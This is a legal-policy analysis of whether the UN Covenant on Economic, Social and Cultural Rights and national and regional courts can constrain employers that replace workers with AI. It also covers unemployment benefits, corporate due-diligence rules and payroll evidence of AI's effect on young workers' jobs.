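# Can socioeconomic human rights law constrain the deployment of labour-replacing AI?

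## The rights involved and what they require of states

Socioeconomic rights are rights to the material conditions of life. Three of them are relevant to people whose work a machine can do: the right to work, the right to social security and the right to an adequate standard of living. Most governments have accepted all three by treaty, and many national constitutions let courts enforce some or all of them. Labour-replacing AI does work that employers used to pay people to do, so they employ fewer people. The question is whether socioeconomic rights can limit this replacement or at least attach duties to it.

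Some of what is at stake already shows in hiring. In *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Michael Santoro, a business professor at Santa Clara University, and Brewer Stone cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 per cent since 2024, while senior roles have held up. Not everyone who loses out this way has a safety net. *Right to Social Security* (2025), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), reports that 52.4 per cent of the world's population has at least one social protection benefit, leaving 3.8 billion people with none.

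Unless socioeconomic rights impose real duties here, a government may expand or scrap retraining and unemployment pay as it likes. If they do impose such duties, a government that does nothing while software displaces part of its workforce may be in breach of a treaty or its own constitution, and a union or redundant worker may have a legal claim. Such a claim is difficult because the treaty binds states, while the decision to replace workers is usually made by a company.

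### The Covenant and its four relevant articles

The main treaty is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (the Covenant), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 16 December 1966 and which entered into force on 3 January 1976. It had 173 parties on 30 April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so, as Santoro and Stone note, it does not bind the country as treaty law. American companies still have to obey the law of the ratifying countries where they operate.

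Article 2 commits each state to take steps towards the full realization of the rights "to the maximum of its available resources". Under this duty, known as progressive realization, a state must move towards full enjoyment of a right as fast as its available resources allow, but need not deliver it at once.

In Article 6, states recognize the right to work, which includes everyone's "opportunity to gain his living by work which he freely chooses or accepts". They agree to support it through measures such as vocational guidance and training, and policies to achieve "full and productive employment". Article 7 covers working conditions, including fair wages, a decent living for workers and their families, safety, rest and reasonable hours. It mostly helps people who still have work, and might help a worker whose pay drops because software now does the skilled half of the job. Workers who lose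 their jobs entirely have to rely on other provisions.

States recognize everyone's right to social security, including social insurance, in Article 9. Article 11 covers the right to an adequate standard of living, including food, clothing and housing, and to "the continuous improvement of living conditions". Neither article requires a person to have had a job, which will matter for people who never find work because of AI.

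These articles are short and need interpreting. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (the UN Committee), the expert body that reviews states' compliance, interprets them in general comments, which are authoritative but not binding. The two that matter most here are *General Comment No. 18* (2006), on the right to work, and *General Comment No. 19* (2008), on social security.

General Comment 18, which the UN Committee adopted in November 2005, does not mention automation. No update was close in early 2026. According to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Concludes Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026), the members held "an initial reflection" on AI that February, while the general comment they were drafting concerned armed conflict. Anyone applying Article 6 to AI is therefore extending a text written for plant closures, privatization and the informal economy.

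### Respect, protect and fulfil

The UN Committee sorts the duties that come with every Covenant right into three types. The duty to respect requires the state not to interfere with the right. The duty to protect requires it to stop third parties from interfering. The duty to fulfil requires it to act to make the right a reality, through laws, budgets and programmes.

The state's duty depends on who deploys the AI. When a ministry replaces its own clerks with software, the state is acting directly, so a claim against it would start from the duty to respect. Such a claim is not very promising, because the UN Committee's examples of what this duty forbids are forced labour and unequal access to decent work, and an ordinary redundancy is neither. When a bank or a call-centre operator replaces its staff, the duty to protect applies, and the complaint is that the state allowed the replacement,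 or allowed it on unfair terms.

States have a duty to fulfil the right to work regardless of who replaces workers with AI. The UN Committee divides this duty into facilitating, promoting and providing. States facilitate the right through measures such as vocational education, and promote it by informing the public. They must provide when people cannot realize the right themselves "for reasons beyond their control". A translator whose clients have all moved to machine translation fits that description fairly easily. The state must then provide mostly policy measures: an employment plan, more money for reducing unemployment, employment services, and a compensation mechanism for people who lose their jobs.

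The UN human rights office has since applied the three duties to AI, in a report of 18 June 2026. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report covers the full life of an AI system and asks states to base their approach on human rights due diligence, meaning systematic checks for harm. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the duties run from design and procurement through to sale and operation, and the concern is greatest for high-risk public and military uses. The report helps a claimant argue that these duties cover AI in general, but it helps less on redundancy, which is very different from military use.

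### Why there is no right to a particular job

The most important limit on any claim is that the right to work is not "an absolute and unconditional right to obtain employment", as the UN Committee wrote in General Comment 18. Ten years later, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) made the same point about individual posts in *Realization of the right to work* (2015), which says that freedom to work implies no "absolute right to a specific job", although people may pursue the occupation they choose without unjustified barriers.

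The wording and structure of the Covenant support reading the right to work as not guaranteeing any particular job. Article 6 refers to an opportunity to earn a living, which a person can keep after losing one job. In a market economy the state does not hold most of the jobs, and the UN Committee accepts that the Covenant does not bind private enterprises, though it thinks they have responsibilities. The state's principal duty is to adopt, as quickly as possible, measures aimed at full employment. Because the right belongs to everyone, a rule that froze existing jobs in place would also have to be fair to people without those jobs, including any whom the new technology might have employed.

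In *AI, Unemployment, and Human Rights* (2026), Areesh Siddiqui, a law student at VU Amsterdam, concludes that the bar for states is low because international law holds them accountable for failing to make an effort, not for whether the effort works. This is about right for outcomes, since no state breaches Article 6 merely because AI has raised its unemployment rate. But the UN Committee also set out duties that take effect at once, whatever a state's level of development. States must take "deliberate, concrete and targeted" steps towards full realization, and they must not discriminate, even through measures with an unintended discriminatory effect. Siddiqui cites an International Labour Organization finding that women are 2.5 times as likely as men to be affected by generative AI at work. If displacement is that uneven, the discrimination argument may be stronger than the argument about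 jobs in general.

Then there are the core obligations, the minimum that the UN Committee says every state must secure first. For the right to work they include at least these:

- ensuring access to employment, especially for disadvantaged and marginalized people, that permits a life of dignity;
- avoiding any measure that leads to discrimination against such people, in the public or the private sector, or that weakens the mechanisms protecting them;
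- adopting and carrying out a national employment strategy that addresses the concerns of all workers, drawn up with employers' and workers' organizations, with indicators and benchmarks for periodic review.

None of these is a number of jobs. The strategy is probably the most useful to a claimant, because a government either has one or does not, and the document can be read. A strategy with nothing in it about AI, in a country where clerical hiring is collapsing, would be hard to describe as addressing the concerns of all workers. (How courts and the UN Committee test whether a state has done enough is a separate matter, with its own case law.)

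### Dismissal, flexibility and the duty to regulate companies

Although there is no right to keep a job, the UN Committee reads Article 6 as including a right not to lose one unfairly. It cites the International Labour Organization's Termination of Employment Convention of 1982, which requires valid grounds for dismissal and legal redress for workers dismissed without justification. General Comment 18 does not list valid grounds, so national labour courts have had to decide whether replacing a worker with a cheaper system is one.

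The UN Committee's passage on labour-market flexibility applies to measures taken by states, so it does not cover an employer that buys software under existing law. The Committee wrote that measures to increase flexibility must not "render work less stable" or reduce workers' social protection. Taken literally, this would condemn almost any reform that made dismissal easier, such as loosening redundancy law so that firms can adopt AI faster. The OHCHR report similarly opposes governments cutting labour protection "under the guise of creating jobs". The UN Committee also counts the repeal of laws against unlawful dismissal as a retrogressive measure, a deliberate step backwards that needs special justification. A government that scrapped such laws to speed up automation would therefore be in a far weaker position than one that never strengthened them.

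When private companies deploy labour-replacing AI, the state's obligations depend on its duty to regulate them. In its chapter on violations, the UN Committee says that a state can breach the Covenant by omission, for example if its rules for companies do not stop them from violating other people's right to work, or if it leaves workers unprotected against unlawful dismissal. This is the closest either general comment comes to a duty to control labour-replacing AI. But the duty is circular, because a state fails to protect people only if there is something to protect them from. If the right to work is not a right to a job, then a company that makes people redundant lawfully, with notice and for a real business reason, has arguably violated nobody's right, and the state has no violation to prevent.

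A claimant can answer this with two passages from the text. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the UN Committee describes the omission more loosely, as failing to stop people from "impeding" the right of others to work, and mass replacement could impede the opportunity to earn a living even if each dismissal was fair. The UN Committee also wrote that each state must do everything necessary for people to be "protected from unemployment and insecurity in employment". Both passages give the claimant substantial support, but neither specifies what the regulation must contain, and in the same paragraph as the second, the UN Committee grants each state a margin of discretion over its choice of measures.

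Santoro and Stone take the strong view that under Articles 6 and 7 states "cannot passively allow automation to displace workers", and argue that the law needed to govern AI at work largely exists. They conclude that states must fund retraining, guidance and job placement, and must legislate and inspect against abusive scheduling, stressful monitoring and unfair dismissal by opaque systems. These duties are more modest than the quotation suggests, since none would stop a company from replacing its workers. The duty to fund retraining has firm support because training is in the text of Article 6.

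### What unemployment protection must cover

Article 9 fills part of the gap. General Comment 19 of the UN Committee names nine branches of social security, including unemployment. States "must endeavor" to provide benefits that cover the loss or lack of earnings when a person cannot "obtain or maintain suitable employment". Someone who cannot "obtain" employment may never have had a job, so the benefit is not, in principle, limited to people who have been dismissed.

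Benefits should last for an adequate period after a job loss. When they run out, the state should still protect the person adequately, for instance through social assistance, which is based on need instead of past contributions. The system should also cover part-time, casual and seasonal workers, the self-employed, and people in atypical forms of work in the informal economy. Some of the occupations most exposed to AI, such as translation and illustration, have many freelancers, and insurance schemes built around a single long-term employer tend not to cover them.

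The UN Committee also requires benefits to be adequate in amount and duration, so that people can afford an adequate standard of living and health care. In contributory schemes, benefits should be reasonably related to earnings and contributions. A skilled worker who paid in for twenty years could use this to argue against a flat subsistence payment.

These obligations have weak points. A duty to "endeavor" is weaker than a duty to "ensure". The core obligation in General Comment 19 is a minimum level of benefits that covers at least essential health care, basic shelter, water and sanitation, food and the most basic education. A state that cannot afford this minimum for every risk may, after wide consultation, choose a core group of risks to cover first, and unemployment need not be one of them. The government of a poor country with a large informal sector might lawfully put health care and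 old age ahead of displaced call-centre workers. Rich countries will find it much harder to plead a lack of resources, because a state that gives this reason for missing the minimum must show that it made every effort to use what it had.

### Which right answers which harm

AI can harm a worker in several ways, and the right that helps with one may be no use for another.

| Harm | Where a claim would start | Main difficulty |
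|---|---|---|
| Losing a job | Article 6: valid grounds for dismissal, and redress | The employer may have valid grounds |
| Never being hired | Article 6: training, access to first jobs, the national employment strategy; Article 9 for people unable to obtain work | No dismissal and no identifiable employer |
| Losing income | Article 9, with Article 11 behind it; Article 7 if the worker keeps the job on lower pay | The duty depends on the state's resources |
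| Losing benefits | Article 9: limits on withdrawing or reducing them | The state may be able to justify the cut |

Never being hired is the hardest of these to turn into a legal claim, and it may prove to be the most common. A firm that stops recruiting juniors because an AI system does their work dismisses nobody, so unfair-dismissal law does not apply. The young developers in the Stanford figures may be in this position. Dawn's *Trade and AI cloud job outlook* gives an International Labour Organization estimate of 12.4 per cent youth unemployment in 2025, with about 260 million young people in neither work, education nor training, alongside a warning that AI and automation could make things worse. The UN Committee called first jobs a route to economic self-reliance and told states to adopt education and training policies that help the young, and young women in particular, to get them.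 Because this is a duty to have a policy, a young person who cannot find work could complain that the policy is missing or useless, but not that they were refused a particular post, unless the refusal was discriminatory.

Labour-replacing AI could also cause people who have never worked near an AI system to lose benefits. Where wages fund pensions and unemployment insurance, lower total wages mean less money for everyone the scheme covers. The UN Committee applies "a strong presumption" that the Covenant prohibits deliberate cuts, and requires the state to justify any it makes. It also says that schemes should be sustainable. A government with a shrinking payroll base would find it hard to meet both demands.

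### Ban, condition, price and cushion

A right can constrain labour-replacing AI in four quite different ways, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A ban, such as a rule that only a human may perform a certain job, makes a deployment unlawful whatever the employer offers in return. The Covenant contains no such ban, and the two general comments do not call for one. A government could try to justify a ban as a way of carrying out its duty to protect, but it would face objections, some based on the Covenant itself, since Article 15 also recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress.

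A condition allows deployment only after the employer has taken a step such as consulting the workforce or offering retraining. Human rights law supports such conditions, but indirectly. Article 6 makes training a task for the state. The UN Committee wants workers' organizations involved in the national employment strategy, and calls collective bargaining "a tool of fundamental importance" in forming employment policy. It does not require an individual company to consult its staff before installing a system. That requirement has to come from national law or a collective agreement.

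A state that puts a price on automation allows it but makes the employer pay severance, damages or a levy. The UN Committee emphasizes the need for "a compensation mechanism in the event of loss of employment" and says that victims of a violation should have adequate reparation. It does not say who should fund the mechanism. Making employers pay would raise the cost of automation and might lead some to do less of it, whereas paying from the treasury would leave their incentives unchanged.

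In that case the constraint is a duty on the state to soften the effects through benefits, retraining, job services and plans against unemployment. The Covenant is strongest here, because Article 9, Article 11 and the training clause of Article 6 all support that duty.

Severance set high enough will stop a deployment as effectively as a ban, and a duty to consult can delay one until the employer gives up. But an employer that pays the severance or completes the consultation has acted lawfully, unlike one that defies a ban. Measures that only cushion job losses, such as unemployment benefits, do not restrict the employer. A government with a serious employment strategy and generous benefits could therefore satisfy most of what the UN Committee asks while companies replaced workers as fast as they liked. The remaining constraints on companies would be the rules against discrimination and unfair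 dismissal, which apply to the employer's own decision, but only as far as national law provides.

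## Where a claim can be brought, and against whom

Legal protection and access to a judge vary widely between countries. A bank clerk in Bogotá whose employer replaces her with software can, in some circumstances, get a ruling on her constitutional rights within ten days. India's constitution gives the state a duty to pursue the right to work but bars courts from enforcing that duty, so a clerk in Mumbai would have to rely on another right. The table covers five countries whose courts have decided important social-rights cases, and three international bodies.

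| Forum | Who may start a case | Rights that could help a displaced worker | Whom a ruling binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African courts | Anyone affected, or someone acting for a group or in the public interest | Social security; fair labour practices | The state, and private parties to whom the right applies |
| Colombian judges, by tutela | Any person, without a lawyer | Fundamental rights, including work | The authority or company sued |
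| Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, for an unconstitutional omission | A closed list, including parties in Congress and national union confederations | Workers' rights that still need a statute | The legislature |
| India's Supreme Court and High Courts | Anyone affected, or a public-interest petitioner | Livelihood, as part of the right to life | Mainly the state |
| Portugal's Constitutional Court | Parties to a lawsuit, on appeal; a closed list of officials and MPs | Job security; social security | The parties, or everyone if the Court strikes a law down generally |
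| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | The Inter-American Commission or a state, after a petition that anyone may file | Economic and social rights under the American Convention | The state |
| European Committee of Social Rights | Unions, employers' organizations, some NGOs | Articles of the European Social Charter that the state has accepted | Nobody, strictly speaking |
| UN Committee | People under the jurisdiction of 31 states | All Covenant rights | Nobody, strictly speaking |

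### National courts

Sections 26 and 27 of South Africa's 1996 constitution give everyone a right of access to housing, health care, food, water and social security, and courts enforce them. The constitution contains no general right to work. Section 22 lets citizens choose their trade or occupation freely, so they can use it to challenge an unreasonable licensing rule but not a shortage of jobs. A South African claim about AI would therefore probably concern income after job loss, and section 27 expressly includes social assistance for people who cannot support themselves. Claimants need not be personally affected. In January 2025, after a research institute and a campaign group sued, the High Court in Pretoria struck down several rules that kept poor adults from getting a monthly relief grant. The government sought to appeal.

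The ten-day limit in Colombia applies to the tutela, a fast, informal action for the protection of fundamental rights. The law allows a tutela against a private party to whom the claimant is subordinate, such as an employer. But the claimant has to go to the labour courts if they offer an adequate remedy, unless she faces irreparable harm. The Constitutional Court has been most willing to allow a tutela over dismissal for workers to whom it gives extra job security, such as pregnant women, people with disabilities and union leaders. So if a bank replaces two clerks on the same day and one is pregnant, she may have a ruling within two weeks while her colleague waits for the labour court.

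In Brazil, Article 7 of the constitution lists workers' rights, some of which depend on a statute that Congress has to pass. If Congress does not pass it, the bodies on the closed list can ask the Supreme Federal Court to declare an unconstitutional omission. The Court's 2025 ruling on protection from automation came from such a request. Individuals can instead seek a writ of injunction when a missing law prevents them from using a constitutional right. In those cases the Court can do more than reprimand Congress. In 2007, because no law covered strikes by civil servants, it applied the private-sector strike law to them until Congress legislated.

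India's constitution lists the right to work among its Directive Principles, which courts cannot enforce. The Supreme Court partly overcame this limit in *Olga Tellis v Bombay Municipal Corporation* (1985), a case that pavement and slum dwellers brought against their eviction. They argued that they lived near their work and would lose it if evicted. The Court agreed that the right to life in Article 21, which courts do enforce, includes a right to a livelihood. It also held that nobody can compel the state to provide work. A person can challenge the loss of a livelihood without a fair procedure, but the Court still allowed the city to clear the pavements after the monsoon. An Indian government clerk whose ministry dismissed her without a hearing could use this ruling, but it would be of very little use to a graduate whom nobody hires.

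Portugal gives workers the strongest text of the five. Article 53 of its constitution guarantees job security and forbids dismissal without just cause, and under Article 18 this binds private employers as well as the state. A worker can rely on Article 53 in an ordinary lawsuit. A tenth of the members of parliament, the Ombudsman and certain other office-holders can also ask the Constitutional Court to strike down a statute for everyone. In 2013, at the request of opposition members, the Court struck down a rule that freed employers from having to look for another suitable post before making a worker redundant. A government that loosened redundancy law to speed up automation could expect the same kind of challenge.

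### Regional bodies

A claimant who loses in Brazil or Colombia can petition the Inter-American system. The Commission examines the petition first and decides whether to send the case to the Court, so a judgment usually takes many years. The judgment binds the state. The American Convention on Human Rights deals with economic and social rights mainly in Article 26, a short clause on their progressive development. The Court first found a state in breach of Article 26 in 2017, in a case about job stability, and has found other breaches since. The United States signed the Convention but did not ratify it, so the Court cannot hear cases against it.

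In Europe the better route is the European Social Charter, the Council of Europe's treaty on social rights. Under its collective complaints procedure, a union or other qualified organization can complain to the European Committee of Social Rights that a state's law or practice violates the Charter, without first finding a victim or going through the national courts. This matters for labour-replacing AI because the damage is often spread over thousands of people and no single case looks unlawful. A union could complain, for example, that national law lets firms shed whole departments with no duty to retrain anyone. The Charter commits states to aim for as high and stable a level of employment as possible, and the 1996 revised version also protects workers against dismissal without a valid reason.

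The procedure has two weaknesses. First, only about sixteen states have accepted it, including Portugal, France, Italy and Spain but not Germany or the United Kingdom. Second, the Committee of Social Rights can only declare a breach, and the Committee of Ministers, in which the governments themselves sit, handles the follow-up.

Unions everywhere can also file a "representation" with the ILO, claiming that a state is not observing an ILO convention it has ratified, such as the one on termination of employment. The ILO's Governing Body can then publish the complaint and the state's reply, which puts pressure on the government but gives individual workers no remedy.

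### The UN complaints procedure

The Covenant has no complaints procedure, but a separate treaty, the *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (text from the Centre for International Law), adds one. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 2008, and it entered into force on 5 May 2013, according to the *Individual Communication Guide* from GI-ESCR, an organization that campaigns for these rights. Individuals and groups can complain to the UN Committee that their state has violated any Covenant right. They must first have exhausted the remedies available in their own country, unless those take unreasonably long.

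Few people have access to it. Committee member Ludovic Hennebel told governments that only 31 of the Covenant's parties, fewer than a fifth, had joined the Protocol, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Holds Annual Meeting with States* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* lists Portugal, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Argentina, among others. It does not list Brazil, Colombia, India or South Africa, so Portugal is the only one of the five countries above whose residents can complain to the UN Committee. China has not joined either.

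By Hennebel's figures, the Committee had received almost 400 complaints and reached 236 final decisions. It discontinued 180 of those cases, disposed of 31 on admissibility and ruled on the merits in only 25, finding a violation in 22. Most of these cases have little to do with work. According to UN Geneva, all the complaints that the Committee examined in February 2026 concerned housing, as did all those it examined the previous September (UN Geneva 2025). The closest helpful precedent is probably *Trujillo Calero v Ecuador* (2018), a social security case in which the Committee found a violation after the authorities refused a pension to a woman who had spent years as an unpaid domestic worker and had made voluntary contributions. A self-employed illustrator with gaps in her insurance record could cite it.

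The Committee's decisions, called "views", are recommendations. The state must give them "due consideration" and reply in writing within six months, but no court or police force enforces them. They may be most useful domestically, where a national judge or a parliamentary opposition can draw on them.

The Committee also has an inquiry procedure, which would suit mass displacement better because it does not depend on a single victim. The Committee can investigate grave or systematic violations in a country if it receives reliable information about them, but only if the state has made a separate declaration. The Dutch Treaty Database lists five such states: Belgium, El Salvador, Finland, Portugal and San Marino.

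The Committee's chair, Preeti Saran, told the same meeting with states that the treaty bodies had lost over 30 per cent of their meeting time in 2025 because of the UN's cash crisis. The backlog of complaints has still fallen, from 144 in 2024 to 79.

### The state as defendant

In all the international forums the defendant is the state, because states are the parties to the treaties. If a private company replaced the workers, the claimant has to show that the state failed in its duty to protect. Under the UN Committee's General Comment 24 (2017), states must prevent companies from infringing Covenant rights, and should do this by adopting laws that require companies to exercise human rights due diligence. A state can breach the duty by failing to prevent conduct whose harmful effect was reasonably foreseeable, even if there were other contributing causes.

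That last point is useful against a government that blames a wave of redundancies on high interest rates or a weak economy. Foreseeability should not be hard to show, since governments have been publishing forecasts of AI's effect on jobs for years. The Committee also accepted that shifting the burden of proof may be justified where the relevant facts lie wholly or partly within a company's exclusive knowledge. However, the duty to protect remains circular under General Comment 24, since a lawful redundancy may still infringe no right.

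### Suing the employer directly

The worker would find it simpler to rely on the right against the employer. She can do so only where constitutional or treaty rights apply between private parties (known as horizontal effect), and countries differ sharply on whether they do.

Portugal's constitution expressly binds private parties. South Africa's Bill of Rights binds them where the nature of the right makes that suitable, and in *Daniels v Scribante* (2017) the Constitutional Court held that this can include positive duties. It ruled that a farm owner could not stop a woman living on the farm from improving her home to a decent standard. The right to fair labour practices in section 23 clearly fits employers, but a worker has to sue under the Labour Relations Act, which puts section 23 into effect, and can rely on the constitution only to challenge the Act or dispute its meaning. In India,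 a Supreme Court majority held in *Kaushal Kishor* (2023) that people can enforce Article 21 against private parties. Read together with *Olga Tellis*, this opens the possibility of a livelihood claim against a private employer, although a duty to keep staff whom the employer no longer needs would be a large further step.

European courts have been more cautious. In 2022 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, refused to let workers rely on the European Social Charter's dismissal article in a lawsuit against a private employer. The European Union's Court of Justice decides article by article whether the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds private employers directly. In 2018 it held that the right to paid leave does. In 2014 it had held that workers' right to information and consultation does not, because that article leaves too much for legislation to fill in. The 2014 ruling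 is the more damaging of the two for cases about AI. Under the same reasoning, the right to work would almost certainly fail too, because its wording doesn't make clear what an individual employer has to do.

A right can also influence a private dispute indirectly, when a judge interprets a vague statutory term such as "just cause", "fair" or "good faith". This indirect influence probably matters more than horizontal effect, because nearly every labour code contains such terms and judges in any country can read them in the light of a constitution or treaty.

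### Why the AI developer is hardest to reach

The company that built the AI system never employed the displaced worker and usually has no contract with her, so labour law gives her no claim against it. It lawfully sold a general tool, and her employer decided on the dismissals. The developer's other customers may have hired more staff because of the tool.

Claims are even harder to bring when the developer is in another country. Under General Comment 24, states should also take steps against infringements of rights abroad by companies they can control. But many leading developers are American, and the United States has not ratified the Covenant. China has ratified it but does not accept complaints. France accepts complaints and is home to Mistral, one of Europe's main developers, though only people under French jurisdiction may complain about France. Including a call-centre worker in Casablanca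 would require an unusually broad reading of jurisdiction.

The ILO's *A moment of choice* (2026), Director-General Gilbert Houngbo's report to that year's International Labour Conference, describes the resulting gap. Many employers buy ready-made systems from outside vendors. They stay legally responsible for complying with labour law but may not understand how the product works, while the providers who designed it "may remain largely outside direct regulatory scrutiny". Houngbo asks whether accountability should extend to providers and leaves the question open. His main concern in that passage is systems that monitor and assess workers. The gap matters less when AI replaces workers, since the employer knows it is cutting jobs, and a claimant who wants severance or retraining needs the employer or the state far more than she needs the developer. The developer would matter mainly for a levy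 on AI services, which would be for parliaments to decide.

### What corporate due-diligence rules add

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) are the common source of due-diligence rules. Under them, states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and victims should have access to a remedy. The companies' responsibility is not a legal obligation in itself. UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026), guidance from the UN's corporate responsibility initiative, applies this responsibility to all companies and includes risks to workers when a company designs, deploys or adopts digital technology. An employer that buys an AI system therefore has to do its own checks rather than leave them to the vendor.

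The UN Working Group on business and human rights took the same view in the Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), which found significant gaps in the law on how states and companies buy and deploy AI they did not develop. It also noted that the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on the subject, lets each state decide how far to apply its measures to private companies that are not acting for public authorities. The European Union's AI Act requires only some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights. The Act treats AI that selects, promotes or dismisses staff as high-risk, but it does not treat a system as high-risk merely because it does the work of staff.

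Some due-diligence duties are now law, including one in France since 2017. The largest French companies must publish a "vigilance plan" covering serious human rights risks in their operations and supply chains, and unions and NGOs can sue if the plan is inadequate. In December 2023, after the union SUD PTT sued, a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan. A union could bring a similar case against a company whose plan ignored a large AI programme. It might win a better plan and some talks, but it would not win back the jobs.

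The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 will apply more widely, but amendments completed in early 2026 limited it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, postponed it to 2029 and dropped the common rule on civil liability, so damages will depend on national law. The directive's annex names fair working conditions, union freedom and equal treatment in employment among the rights it covers. It does not name the right to work, which could be covered only through a residual clause for serious abuses that a company could reasonably have foreseen. As things stand, due diligence gives workers information and an occasion to bargain. It may also produce internal documents that a claimant can use later, such as an assessment in which the company predicted how many people it would no longer need.

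### What international bodies have written about AI and jobs

Claimants have no authoritative statement that the Covenant restricts the replacement of workers by AI. The UN Committee's "initial reflection" on AI in February 2026 produced no published text. Jobs may not have been its main subject, since a speaker at the opening of that session referred members to a new report on AI and creativity by the UN's expert on cultural rights (UNOG Newsroom, *Opening of the 79th Session, Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, 2026). The programme for the Committee's next session, scheduled for 2 to 13 November 2026, lists four state reviews, preparatory questions for four more states and two follow-ups, but not AI (United Nations, *80th session of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*).

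The Committee's most recent general comment, No. 27, adopted in September 2025 on the environmental dimension of sustainable development, also does not mention AI. Javier Surasky, in *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, objects to this omission because AI uses large amounts of energy and water and already affects decisions on climate aid. He wants an interpretative note or a new general comment. The omission is a gap, but it shows little about the Committee's view of employment, because the general comment was about the environment. State reviews may be the quicker way to get the Committee to state a position. Its concluding observations on a country can address AI and unemployment whenever the evidence before it does, and local unions and NGOs can submit that evidence.

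The UN human rights office's report of June 2026 goes further on companies. According to CADE, states must regulate private actors along the whole AI value chain, including developers and infrastructure providers, and should look for collective and cumulative harms as well as individual ones. They should avoid or prohibit uses whose risks cannot be reduced enough. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre adds that the office wants states to remove legal obstacles such as excessive claims of trade secrecy. These steps would help a claimant trying to obtain a company's plans. But the concern raised about work is more intensive monitoring of staff, and neither summary mentions job loss.

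Only the ILO has dealt with job losses at any length. Houngbo writes that existing labour standards offer guidance for adjusting to new technology, including provisions on collective dismissals, income protection and dialogue with unions during restructuring. He is open to further guidance, but his examples are algorithmic management and surveillance. In June 2026 the Labour Conference adopted a new standard on digital work. According to eTrade for all (2026), it protects people who work through online platforms, whatever their employment status. It has no direct bearing on workers replaced by AI.

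The Director-General's report could help a defendant. Houngbo concludes that AI is more likely to transform jobs than to eliminate them at scale, though he calls the evidence partial and evolving. A government accused of ignoring mass displacement would certainly quote that conclusion. A claimant could reply from the same report that even modest changes can hit some groups much harder than others. In high-income countries, 41 per cent of women's employment is potentially exposed to generative AI, against 28 per cent of men's. But these figures measure which tasks the technology could do, and a court will want to know whether these claimants lost their work because of AI.

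## Showing that AI caused the loss of work

How much a claimant has to prove about AI depends on the complaint. The claimant might be an insurance clerk whose employer has dismissed her, a union that says junior office work is disappearing across a sector, or a campaign group that expects mass redundancies within five years.

The clerk has the narrowest task, since a court will usually ask whether she would probably have kept her job if the employer had not brought in AI. Under the ILO's Termination of Employment Convention, a state must either make the employer prove a valid reason for the dismissal or let the tribunal decide from both sides' evidence. Her best evidence is probably the internal business case for the software, if it lists the posts that managers expected to cut. Technical records are harder to get, because the employer may not hold them. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration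 of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that workers find a decision harder to contest when the data, documentation and expertise are held by several contractors. Santoro and Stone, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, propose that employers assess the effect on labour rights before they use AI in areas such as pay or termination. Under their proposal, a missing assessment would create a rebuttable presumption in a dismissal dispute that the employer acted unlawfully.

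The union would sue the state for failing in its duty to protect. It would have to show that the sector lost work, that AI contributed and that the state could have foreseen this. AI need not be the only cause, but the union needs statistics good enough to separate AI's effect from that of other causes. The campaign group has no loss to point to and must rely on forecasts.

### Payroll records

The union's best evidence comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026, first released in August 2025), a Stanford study, uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much a language model could help with or take over their tasks.

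Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. On data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

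Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent across all ages, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. A claim that AI has already destroyed jobs across the economy would therefore fail on this evidence. The US unemployment rate, which was 4.0 per cent in November 2026 according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, doesn't support the claim either.

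The case that AI caused the shortfall in young workers' employment is fairly good. The shortfall persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for interest rates or remote work. It kept growing long after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work.

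A government's expert would attack three weak points in this evidence. The first is education. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points, and allowing for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. (The adjustment for graduates may remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is good at what universities teach.) The second weak point is timing. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so some of the fall reverses a boom. Other economists have found that the decline in exposed jobs started before ChatGPT. The third is that the gap is much smaller in national survey data, at about 2 points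 between 2022 and 2024, against 13 in the payroll sample, which over-represents large firms.

In a summary of the 2026 revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". Defence lawyers will quote that. But a civil court decides what is more likely than not, a lower standard than economists set for a causal finding. A judge could reasonably conclude that AI has contributed to the fall in junior hiring without being able to say by how much.

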